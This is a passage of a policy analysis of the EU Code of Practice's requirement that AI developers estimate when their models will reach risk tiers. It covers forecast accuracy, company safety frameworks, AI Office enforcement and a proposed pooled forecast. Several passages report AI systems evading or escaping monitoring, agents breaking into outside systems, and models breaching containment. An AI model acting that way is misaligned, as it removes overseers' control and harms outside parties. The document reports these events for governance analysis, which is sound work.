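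A range is much easier to test when it comes with a confidence level. A company could say it is 80% confident that the date is between one and five years away, and over many such ranges, about 80% should contain the true date. Some participants in the AI Digest survey gave 80% ranges. These contained the result 87% of the time for RE-Bench, 70% for the hacking benchmark Cybench, and 58% for the combined revenue of three AI companies, so the participants were somewhat overconfident about hacking and very overconfident about revenue.

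Probabilities for several deadlines are better still. The hypothetical developer in the earlier example made four forecasts that anyone can score, from 11% by November 2027 to 90% by May 2029. Their average score would be 0.06 if its model crosses the threshold in May 2028, and 0.44 if no model has crossed it by May 2029.

Even then, it would take many years to learn whether a particular company forecasts well. Suppose it makes one estimate for each of the four specified risks, gives each event an 80% chance of happening on time, and those chances are correct. If the events are independent, there is still a 59% chance that at least one won't happen on time. A regulator should not conclude much from one bad score, and would do better to combine the records of many companies over several years.

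### Where forecasts have been too early

Forecast dates have most often been too late for mathematics, hacking and written tests of biology. Mathematics is the extreme case. Todd describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

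Forecasts for software engineering have a more mixed record. The survey participants and Pimpale and colleagues overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified by six to seven percentage points. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development during 2027, predicted a score of 85% on the same test by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that, overall, measurable progress up to early 2026 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a development that the scenario places a year away would take about 18 months. Todd reports a later estimate of 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, so the scenario was too fast but closer than most forecasts.

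In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen reasonably good arguments that the time horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. They did expand it, but progress was only somewhat faster than before.

Company leaders also tended to predict advances slightly too early. Todd estimates that what they predicted for the next six months usually happened in six to 18 months. Their record is relevant because the same companies produce the timing estimates, and inside knowledge of training plans does not seem to have made their leaders too cautious. But chief executives also make public remarks for other reasons, including to attract investors, whereas a company that gave a regulator an early date for a dangerous tier would have to explain its safeguards. Its estimate to the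 regulator could easily be too late instead.

In biology, more than in other areas, the direction of the error depends on what people were forecasting. In summer 2025, the nonprofit Active Site randomly divided 153 novices into two groups and gave them eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Both groups had the internet, and one also had AI models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

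Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict what share of novices would complete all three wet lab tasks with and without AI. The median forecasts were 27% with AI and 12% without. The actual rates were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Virologists made the worst predictions, expecting 40% of the AI group to succeed, while superforecasters expected 16%.

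Models from roughly the same period beat virologists on a written test years earlier than forecast, but gave beginners no measurable help with these tasks. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could have missed a modest effect, and newer models may help more. After seeing the result, the forecasters expected 7% of people in the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

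This also makes it harder to judge the 30% chance that AI Digest participants gave to OpenAI raising its CBRN level. Epoch AI concludes that they underestimated how much models could help people without expertise. The 30% was clearly too low as a forecast of OpenAI's decision, but it may have been too high as a forecast of what a novice could do in a laboratory with the models of mid-2025. OpenAI reasonably treated its model as High because it could not rule out the danger, but that decision does not show that the danger existed.

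The record therefore supports estimating an earlier date for a cyber tier than intuition suggests, particularly if the tier depends on a test score. The support is much weaker in biology, where a tier may depend on how much practical help a model provides, which nobody has yet forecast well. The one forecast described here of a risk level for harmful manipulation was never resolved because OpenAI removed the category.

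## What developers have promised and published

OpenAI's public summary of its EU framework, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* give no dates for reaching any risk tier. The closest thing to a published estimate is one sentence in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), which the company maintains alongside its policy. That sentence covers a single risk and gives only the earliest date the company considers plausible.

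The companies may have made fuller estimates in private, since signatories send their complete frameworks to the AI Office and can publish summaries. Outsiders, however, have very little to check:

| Document | Promise to forecast | Date, range or probability | Reasons given | Sign that timing was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) | None | None | None | No notice, but the document is a summary |
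| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1 (April 2026) | None, though alerts signal that a level may be near | None | None | None |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 (July 2026) | None | None | None | None |
| Anthropic, *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (May 2026) | None | Automated research "plausible, as soon as early 2027" | None | General notice of redactions, with no mention of timing |
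| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework (late 2025) | None in the company's announcement | None in the announcement | None in the announcement | None in the announcement |
| Mistral | No full public framework by June 2026 | None | None | Not applicable |

### Tiers without dates at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. It does not state which tier OpenAI's current models have reached, so readers have to infer which tier a timing estimate would be for. For CBRN, it would probably be tier 3, because tier 2 is worded almost the same as High in the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI first treated a model as High for biology in July 2025.

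OpenAI may have no higher tier left to forecast for cyber offence. Astra reached the Critical level, which closely matches tier 3, and the May version of the framework has no tier 4. OpenAI promises to publish a changelog within 30 days of a material update, so the public should at least see any tier it adds.

The framework also has a heading for harmful manipulation, but no tier under it. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and argues that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. This is reasonable because an influence campaign is easier to spot in the behaviour of many accounts than in a laboratory test. But the Code requires tiers for manipulation, so either OpenAI's full framework contains an unpublished one, or the company cannot make one of its four required estimates.

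Some of OpenAI's procedures assume that its staff know roughly how close the next tier is. For example, the company may bring in outside testers for models "approaching or reaching a new risk tier". It also documents the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. Neither procedure requires the company to record a date by which it expects a model to reach the next tier.

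Google DeepMind has one Critical Capability Level each for CBRN, cyber and manipulation, and two for AI research. In April 2026 it added two lower levels, called Tracked Capability Levels. A model reaches the first, for CBRN, if it creates a material risk of attacks that cause "significant but not severe" harm. A model reaches the second if it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out that it will undermine human control.

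These new levels give Google an earlier point at which to act, but they are not forecasts. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a staff member at the research group GovAI, welcomes them but criticises the company for not explaining where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. That boundary matters for timing because, if a model has reached the lower CBRN level, the Code's estimate concerns the move to the higher one. The definitions of the two levels differ only in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe".

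Google's alert thresholds come closer to a forecast. Each one has to sit far enough below its critical level that a later version cannot reach the level unnoticed between two assessments, so the size of the gap depends on the speed of progress:

gap ≥ monthly progress × months between assessments

In a hypothetical case where scores on a hacking test rise by four points a month and assessments are six months apart, Google would have to set its alert at least 24 points below the critical level. Google also says it may test more often or move the alert if progress speeds up. To set these gaps sensibly, its staff need a current score, a threshold and a rate of change, none of which the framework includes. Dividing the remaining distance by the rate gives a rough date for reaching the threshold.

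Google DeepMind defines an alert vaguely: it means only that a model may reach the critical level "in the foreseeable future". If the company then decides that its models are still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, it may raise the alert threshold. It aims to share information with governments only once a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, which is too late for advance notice.

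### Anthropic's one date

In the 5 May 2026 version of its roadmap, Anthropic calls it "plausible, as soon as early 2027" that its models could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. Anthropic defines the automated research threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in almost the same words, so this is a forecast of when its models could reach that risk tier.

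Anthropic's sentence is much less precise than the estimates METR asks for in its template, which give 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, with assumptions and uncertainties, for every risk. Read generously, it gives something like the 10th percentile for only one risk, but "plausible" could mean a 5% chance or a 40% chance.

The missing dates could change what a government does. Suppose two companies both see a 10% chance of reaching the threshold by February 2027. The first sees a 50% chance by August 2027, and the second sees a 50% chance by 2031. Both could truthfully publish Anthropic's sentence, but a government would need to prepare immediately for the first company's models and would probably have years to prepare for the second's.

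In METR's template, the developer also needs the estimate in order to follow its own rules. Before it develops a model that reaches the next cyber tier, it must have security that would stop most attackers from stealing the weights. It can follow that rule only if it has a fair idea, before training starts, of what the model will be able to do.

The best feature of Anthropic's estimate is that it connects the date to safeguards. Anthropic expects to have met most of the goals in the roadmap by the time its models can automate research. Six of the seven goals are due by 1 January 2027, including a system for testing its own safeguards and comprehensive records of its internal AI development. The seventh, a broad strengthening of security across the company, is due on 1 July 2027. If the earliest date is right, the models could arrive several months before that work is finished.

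The company also reports publicly on its progress towards these goals. In May it postponed the first phase of an experimental security project from 15 May to 30 September, explaining that it had shifted staff to the broader security work. It keeps no similar record of changes to its forecast, although such a record could also give the old date, the new date and the reason for each change.

#### Whether the forecast came true

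Whether Anthropic's models have already reached the threshold depends on how one reads its definition. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, models meet the threshold if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automated research.

Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally increase computing power threefold and algorithmic efficiency threefold each year, a ninefold gain overall. At double the pace, they would make an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year. Anthropic measures the normal pace over at least three generations of models.

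These numbers would make a proper forecast possible. Anthropic could publish its estimates of the normal and current rates, then give its probability of reaching twice the normal rate by each of several dates.

However, the second route applies either when Anthropic has seen the doubling or when it expects it. The company can therefore declare the threshold met based on a forecast, as it did in its November 2026 statement to US securities regulators. If that declaration counts as the event, it came before the earliest date that Anthropic had called plausible. The forecast is still open if the event is instead a single model that can do the work. Even with percentiles, the estimate would need a rule, fixed in advance, about which kind of evidence counts.

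#### Hints about biological weapons

The roadmap is less specific about another tier. Under the heading "Potential advances in the next few months", Anthropic writes that it is watching for models that could help well-supported teams create biological or chemical weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. It gives no probability and does not predict that models will gain this ability within those months.

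Three weeks after that version of the roadmap, Anthropic changed the threshold. Under the new definition, a model must be able to replace the scarce specialists, perhaps a few hundred people worldwide, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. The definition also covers weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19, whereas the old one required far worse consequences. The first change makes the threshold harder to reach and the second makes it easier, so the earlier hint is of little use in predicting when a model will cross it.

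#### Forecasts that Anthropic needs but does not publish

Anthropic promises a public Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must include a forward-looking part on Anthropic's plans for monitoring and reducing risks, but this part does not cover when the company expects those risks to grow.

One of Anthropic's most important promises depends on a forecast. The company commits to delaying development as needed if it has built, or "will imminently develop", a model that meets the automated research threshold, and if it also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. For as long as it believed it had a significant lead, it would need a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained before going ahead. Anthropic therefore has to estimate when its own models and its competitors' models will reach the threshold, but the policy does not require it to publish either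 estimate.

Anthropic has struggled with such predictions before. Its first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin meant to ensure that its tests gave warning well before a larger model became dangerous. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this margin, because its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It judged the risk minimal at the time but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The company's first attempt at something like a timing requirement failed partly for technical reasons, so secrecy may not explain every missing date.

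The Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to meet legal requirements, would be a natural place for its EU estimates. When Anthropic announced the framework, it described tiers for cyber offence, CBRN, and sabotage and loss of control, but did not mention timing or harmful manipulation. If the company relies on this framework to comply with the Code, it has to cover manipulation either in the framework or in a separate document for the AI Office.

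### Company goals with dates

OpenAI has published a date that looks like a forecast of when its models will reach a risk tier for AI research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company reported that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

This is a goal, so outsiders can learn from it what the company is trying to build, but not how likely the company thinks it is to succeed, as they could from a forecast. The target date can differ a good deal from the date the company would forecast, because managers often choose ambitious goals to get people to work together. Anthropic gives this reason for the dated goals in its roadmap. A company could sensibly announce a goal that it has only a 40% chance of meeting on time.

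The goal still gives an outsider who knows nothing else a reason to take a crossing by early 2028 more seriously. OpenAI presumably would not organise its research around a date it considered hopeless, and it has already met the earlier goal.

How much more seriously depends on the tier. "Automated AI researcher" could describe a model that matches one competent employee or a system that replaces a whole department, and companies define their tiers on AI research differently:

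| Tier | What the model has to do | Would an automated AI researcher qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, loss of control tier 2 | Match an expert on long, complex tasks and reliably evade several kinds of monitoring | On skill, yes, but evasion is a separate ability |
| OpenAI, loss of control tier 3 | Surpass the best experts on most complex projects, work alone for long periods and escape reliable monitoring | Only if it is better than top researchers and also very stealthy |
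| Google DeepMind, research acceleration level 1 | Have made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Probably, and weaker models might qualify sooner |
| Google DeepMind, research automation level 1 | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at a similar cost | Yes, if it can fill every role cheaply enough |
| Anthropic, automated research | Replace all research staff at up to five times the cost, or double the pace of progress | Probably, if the company can run enough copies |

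OpenAI's tiers fit its goal least well. They combine research skill with the ability to evade monitoring, while the goal concerns only research skill. A model could do excellent research in March 2028 but remain in a lower tier because OpenAI's monitors still catch it misbehaving. It would be much easier to forecast when a model will reach a tier based on research skill alone. OpenAI notes that the parts of its current tiers unrelated to self-improvement are exploratory and may change substantially.

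To turn the goal into an estimate, OpenAI would have to state how likely it is to succeed and how likely the tier is in either case:

P(tier) = P(goal met) × P(tier if met) + P(goal missed) × P(tier if missed)

Suppose OpenAI gives itself a 50% chance of meeting the goal by March 2028. It sees a 60% chance that the resulting model would be in tier 3, and a 10% chance that one of its models would be in tier 3 even if it missed the goal. The probability of reaching the tier by that date is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 35%. (The inputs are invented.)

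The same formula can reveal a contradiction between a company's estimate and its public goal. If OpenAI told the AI Office that its chance of reaching tier 3 was only 5%, while still believing that an automated researcher would have a 60% chance of being in that tier, its chance of meeting its March 2028 goal could be no higher than 0.05 ÷ 0.6, or about 8%. It would in effect be telling the regulator that it expected to miss a goal it was publicly pursuing. The company might have an innocent explanation, such as a belief that its monitoring would remain effective, but would have to provide it.

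OpenAI tends to act when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a tier, which also affects the date. An automated researcher would probably not appear without warning, so in the months before, OpenAI might have models that it could not confidently place below the tier. If it meets the goal on time, it could therefore declare the tier reached before March 2028.

### Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, xAI and Mistral

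In its December 2025 comparison of developers' frameworks, METR found that nine companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Meta but not xAI, specify how often they evaluate their models. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI all have a policy for updating their frameworks, and Microsoft and Meta also describe conditions under which they would halt development.

A testing schedule shows when a company will test whether a model has reached a higher risk tier, not when it expects one to. These findings therefore do not establish whether any of the four companies publishes a forecast, and the lack of dates at OpenAI and Google DeepMind is not evidence either way.

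Estimates might be missing for risks that a developer's tiers do not cover. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Amazon has thresholds for the spread of CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. The threshold for automated AI research covers part of what the Code calls loss of control, but not deception or resistance to shutdown, and none of the three covers harmful manipulation. Amazon has signed the whole Code, so if it has a model with systemic risk, it needs further tiers in its EU framework before it can make all the required estimates.

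Expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no procedure at xAI that connected a crossed threshold to a decision about releasing the model. Without one, predicting when a model will reach a risk tier may be of little use, because reaching it might not change what the company does. The reviewers also found no data on how well xAI's models do AI research, and a forecast about that ability needs at least a starting measurement.

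The reviewers, who collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, also urged Mistral to publish a full safety framework. Mistral has signed the Code, so it may have sent the AI Office a framework without publishing it.

### What independent reviews measured

Reviewers of safety frameworks have focused more on whether risk tiers are clear than on whether companies predict when their models will reach them. The reviewers' scores are still relevant, because a company cannot precisely forecast when its models will reach a vague tier.

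The most detailed review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%. The review's summary of findings does not discuss timing estimates.

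The criterion most relevant to forecasting was whether a company gives numerical thresholds for the warning signs of every risk. No company scored above 25%, and four scored zero. All twelve scored zero for setting a fully numerical limit on the risk they would accept, expressed as a probability multiplied by a severity. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies had sometimes weakened their commitments when they revised their frameworks. Without a changelog that gives reasons, outsiders could not easily tell whether a change was a sensible correction or a retreat.

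These scores predate the 2026 documents. OpenAI has since published tiers for three of the Code's risks, and Anthropic has quantified its definition of doubled progress. The scores also measure only what companies published, so a company with good private forecasts and a sparse public framework would score poorly.

The more recent *AI Safety Index* covers nine companies and 37 indicators, none of them named for forecasting. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers recommended measurable thresholds for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and quantitative ones for Anthropic. They also wanted OpenAI to commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a threshold, which would inform governments promptly but give them no time to prepare beforehand.

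One of the 37 indicators, listed under voluntary commitments, concerns the EU Code. The Future of Life Institute's earlier *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) also used the Code as a benchmark, comparing its measures with the frameworks of companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. For risk tolerance, it used Measure 4.1, on tiers and acceptable risk, rather than Measure 1.1, which contains the timing estimate. A reviewer could grade forecasting by adding a simple indicator, based on METR's form, for whether a company publishes a probability, a deadline and its reasons for each risk. Based on the documents in the table above, Anthropic would receive partial credit for one risk, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind would receive none.

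## How the AI Office receives the estimates and what it can do with them

The AI Office should have far more information than the public, because every signatory with a systemic-risk model must send it an unredacted framework that contains the estimates. Since August 2026, the Commission, acting through the office, can also demand further information, test models and impose fines. However, no published account of the office's work so far describes it using a timing estimate for any of these purposes.

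### Deadlines

The AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the computing threshold for systemic risk, or once it knows that the model will. Under the Code, according to the Future of Life Institute's edition, the developer must first confirm its framework, which means obtaining all internal approvals, within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before placing the model on the EU market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office access to the framework.

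Suppose a new signatory notifies the Commission on 7 June 2027 and wants to release its model on 12 July. It has to confirm its framework by 28 June, two weeks before the release. The AI Office may not see the estimates until a week later, on 5 July, which could leave it only one week to read them before the release. If the company planned to release in December instead, the four-week limit would apply, and the office would have the framework by 12 July, about five months before the release.

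A company that already has a framework must send the AI Office each updated version within five business days. It should correct an outdated estimate without waiting for its next assessment, which is due at least every 12 months. However, the AI Office cannot easily tell when the company's staff have changed their minds about an estimate.

The rules are stricter for the framework than for the Model Report. A developer acting in good faith may deliver a Model Report up to 15 business days late if it first sends an interim version, and it may redact anything national security law requires it to withhold. The Code provides neither exception for the framework. It also has no instructions for a developer whose cyber estimate is based on classified tests.

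### Confidentiality and publication

Under the Code, the AI Office handles the information it receives according to Article 78 of the AI Act. This article protects trade secrets and other confidential business information, and requires authorities to secure the data they collect and delete it once they no longer need it. Timing estimates need this protection because they can reveal a company's training plans.

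If the office applied the deletion rule too readily, it might not have a copy of a 2026 forecast to check in 2029. The office could reasonably argue that it needs to keep old estimates to judge how far to trust new ones.

Article 78 also allows authorities to exchange information and issue warnings, so the AI Office could probably tell national cybersecurity agencies that developers expect a certain capability within a year, without naming any company or disclosing its training plans.

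The duty to publish is much weaker than the duty to file. A signatory must publish a summary of its framework only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". It may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. It need not publish a summary if all its models count as similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that has met the Code's conditions for a safe reference model.

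The Code lists what a published summary of a Model Report has to include, but not what a summary of a framework has to include. A company can therefore leave its timing estimates out of a framework summary, and the absence of dates from OpenAI's public summary does not show that OpenAI broke the Code. One could argue that publication is sometimes necessary, because hospitals and power companies can't prepare if only the AI Office is told the estimated date. A developer would answer that the AI Office can warn them.

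### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). For models on the market before the rules first applied in August 2025, enforcement begins only in 2027 (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). This delay matters little for the leading developers, which have all released newer models.

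The European Commission plans to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. Leaving timing estimates out of a framework would be an obvious failure to do so. But the AI Act itself does not require a forecast, and signatories may withdraw from the Code at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that refused to give dates could try to show that it assesses and reduces its risks in some other way, so a fine for a missing estimate alone seems unlikely.

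A misleading estimate could be riskier for the company. The AI Office can formally request the evidence behind an estimated date, and the Act allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Mätzler notes that the office has also launched a whistleblower tool. An employee could use it to report, for example, that the company's internal forecast was a year earlier than the one it filed.

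Under the Act, the Commission can require a company to reduce a systemic risk after an evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern. An estimate that a company's models will soon reach a higher risk tier could lead the AI Office to ask questions and then test a model, but the Commission could not order new safeguards based on the estimate alone.

The Commission sent the first formal requests on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described some of their contents in Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations and how they monitor models after release. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.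 If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

Virkkunen did not mention timing estimates. She added that some developers had not received a request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months. The Commission may therefore have discussed forecasts with those companies informally.

The Commission took a harder tone in September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems. A spokesperson said that the EU could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

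The Commission then sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, some of them from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts it had appointed in June. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Commission asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. That question is the closest to future risk, but it is still about what current models can do.

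### What an estimate could change

A date is useful to a regulator if it leads the regulator to do something earlier or differently. The main possibilities are these:

| Possible use | How an estimate would help | What the AI Office is known to have done |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for information | Ask a company that expects to reach a tier soon for its evidence and plans | Sent requests about security, monitoring and incidents |
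| Evaluations | Prepare tests and find qualified testers before the model exists | Called for experts to attend a workshop on evaluations in January 2027 |
| Staffing | Hire specialists in the risk likely to grow next | Appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing |
| Guidance | Explain what an adequate estimate contains | Discussed forecasting methods with signatories |
| Checks on safeguards | Compare the date with when the safeguards will be ready | No documented check based on an estimate |

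Only the discussion of forecasting methods clearly relates to the timing estimates. The office may privately use the estimates when deciding whom to question or hire, but the published accounts don't show that it does.

The check on safeguards would probably be the most valuable use of the estimates. Suppose a company estimates a 10% chance of reaching the next cyber tier by September 2027 and a 50% chance by March 2028. The safeguards for that tier take nine months to build, and the company plans to start in April 2027. They would be ready in January 2028, two months before the median date but four months after the 10% date. The AI Office could ask the company to start earlier, or to explain what it would do if a model reached the tier in September.

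The framework alone may not contain enough information for this comparison. A signatory must describe in broad terms the safeguards that each tier requires, but it doesn't have to say when it will finish them. The office would have to request that date separately or try to infer it from the Model Report, which covers new safeguards planned for later models.

Estimates could also help the office decide when to prepare its own tests. Imagine that it costs €2 million to prepare a biology evaluation in advance, and that being unprepared when the model arrives would cost the equivalent of €16 million in delays and emergency work. Preparing now is worthwhile if the chance of needing the evaluation before the office could otherwise have it ready is above 2 ÷ 16, or 12.5%. An estimate that gives only a middle date two years away might persuade the office to wait. If the company also reports a 20%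 chance within the next year, the office should start. (All these figures are invented.)

The January workshop on "embedded" evaluations could eventually lead to a way of checking the estimates. In these evaluations, independent evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access like an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks, among other things, whether they should see models that the company uses only internally and receive advance notice of new training methods. An evaluator with that access could compare the company's filed estimate with the evidence its staff have.

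Such checks would address a complaint in an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk describes. Its signatories, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them. They mention claims about computing power and test results, which are both common inputs to a timing estimate.

Guidance would take less work than inspections and could improve every company's estimates at once. The AI Office could recommend that companies give the dates by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching a tier, and that they keep a record of old forecasts. It may clarify concepts in the Code whenever it considers this appropriate, and it has promised to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. To make these recommendations requirements of the Code,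 it would have to invite signatories to sign the new text.

### Who would read the estimates

The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the safety chapter doubted that the AI Office had the staff to follow the technology. In their July 2025 statement, they praised its employees but wrote that there were few of them and they constantly faced urgent deadlines, so it was "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". They recommended a technical foresight unit staffed by people with a strong record of work on advanced models. They also wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to grow to 200, with better pay and faster hiring for technical experts.

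Using the estimates requires this kind of expertise. If ten signatories each gave one estimate for each of the four specified risks, the AI Office would receive 40 dates based on ten different sets of tiers. Before the dates can be compared, someone has to work out whether one company's third cyber tier corresponds to another's second, and whether each company's assumptions are plausible.

The office has gained some capacity since the warning, including the scientific adviser and the expert panel, and has begun taking stock of technological developments. In November this work covered AI capabilities, incidents, industrial use and the automation of AI research, and the office discussed it with an advisory group of outside organisations and then with the member states. Neither the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* nor its *AI Board holds its tenth meeting*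 (2026) connects the work to developers' estimates.

The panel's members could be very good judges of a forecast, but the panel is not a foresight unit, and the AI Office still needs its own staff to read each new framework when it arrives. Members serve in a personal capacity and develop their work together with the office. In November, they discussed initial projects on evaluations and on risks that include all four specified in the Code.

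### The proposal for a common forecast

The AI Office could get more out of the estimates by collecting them in a standard form. It discussed this with developers in the Signatory Taskforce, a group that signatories set up to apply the Code consistently and that the office chairs.

The Taskforce considered forecasting at its third meeting, on 27 March 2026, where the Forecasting Research Institute gave a presentation. Participants discussed having signatories answer questions about the four specified risks twice a year, with the organisers pooling and anonymising the answers. According to CADE, participants also considered using the pooled answers in risk assessments. The forecast could also cover the trends behind AI progress, such as the growth of computing power, the efficiency of algorithms and the supply of data.

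The Code has required the timing estimate and allowed the use of aggregate forecasts since July 2025. Only the plan to produce an aggregate forecast together was new. Some coverage confused this plan with the existing rule. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes the timing estimate as a "central proposal" of the meeting.

Signatories had doubts about how often they would be asked for estimates and how the exercise would relate to compliance. Asking twice a year does not seem excessive, because the results of an annual survey would often be out of date before the next one. At METR's latest measured pace, AI models' time horizon more than triples in six months.

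The concern about compliance is more substantial. A company might answer the survey candidly and then find that its answer contradicts the date in its framework. It might also wonder whether taking part would satisfy the Code. Under the current text, taking part would not be enough, because a shared forecast can inform a company's own estimate but not replace it.

There is no public record of what the AI Office decided afterwards. The Taskforce met again on 17 July and discussed copyright, the monitoring of models after release, and clauses that let a developer proceed because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe model. Neither CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) nor CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* mentions the common forecast. Both record a closing update on current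 initiatives, which may have included it.

The clauses about competitors give developers another reason to want a common forecast, because a company can't sensibly plan for a rival's dangerous model without some idea of when it might appear. But a company could also misuse the forecast by treating an early industry date as an excuse to weaken its own safeguards in advance. The AI Office told signatories in July that the competitor clauses are only for exceptional circumstances.

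### What pooling gains and loses

Pooling the estimates brings together evidence that no single company has. One developer may have learned that a training method is producing smaller gains, while another has just found a better method. Pooling also lets some of the companies' separate errors cancel out, although it won't help if every company relies on the same trend and that trend changes.

Anonymity may also make the answers more honest. A developer that tells the AI Office it expects a dangerous model in eight months invites questions about its safeguards. Giving the same answer in an anonymous survey is much less risky. If the survey used the same tiers as the frameworks, the office could compare the survey answers with the filed estimates. A median date a year earlier in the survey would suggest that companies choose later dates when their names are attached.

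Pooling the estimates can hide the developer most likely to reach a tier soon. Suppose five developers each estimate the chance that they will have a model beyond a certain cyber tier within a year. Four answer 5% and the fifth answers 60%. The median is 5% and the average is 16%, but by the developers' own figures, the chance that at least one of them will have such a model is at least 60%. A government that planned around the median would therefore be underprepared.

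The organisers could reduce this problem by asking each company when *any* developer will reach the tier. The answers would then concern the same event, so it would make sense to combine them. The median could still hide the answer of the one company that knows it is about to reach the tier. Publishing the full spread of answers would reveal that a company disagrees, but the industry is so small that people might guess which one.

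A common forecast should therefore supplement the companies' individual estimates. The AI Office already receives those estimates with the companies' names attached, and it can find the earliest date among them without publishing anything.

### Competition law

Sharing estimates with rivals might raise a competition problem, although sending them to a regulator raises no obvious one. EU competition law restricts the exchange of strategic plans between competitors, because companies can use such information to coordinate without an explicit agreement. A forecast that mentions computing power and training schedules could reveal when a company will launch its next product. The AI Office's role as chair would not necessarily protect the companies, since neither the Code nor the common forecast is compulsory.

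A careful design could avoid most of the risk. An independent body could collect each company's answers, keep them from the other companies and release only pooled results. It could ask when a capability will exist, but not about prices, customers or release dates.

Small numbers are again the weak point. If the organisers publish an average, each of the *n* participants can subtract its own answer and work out the average of the others:

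others' average = (n × published average − own answer) ÷ (n − 1)

If only two companies take part, each can work out the other's exact answer from the average, but with ten the average reveals little about any one company. A median reveals less than an average, but it is also the most likely to hide a single early date. The organisers could publish the median and give the AI Office the full set of answers in confidence.

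Companies would face a more serious legal question if they used the forecast to agree on a joint delay. EU law expressly lists agreements that limit technical development among those it may prohibit, but allows exceptions for agreements with sufficient benefits. Developers that wanted to slow down together for safety reasons would need legal advice first. Answering a survey twice a year is a much smaller step, and competition law looks like a reason to design the survey carefully rather than abandon it.

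## Whether the estimates are informative or a formality

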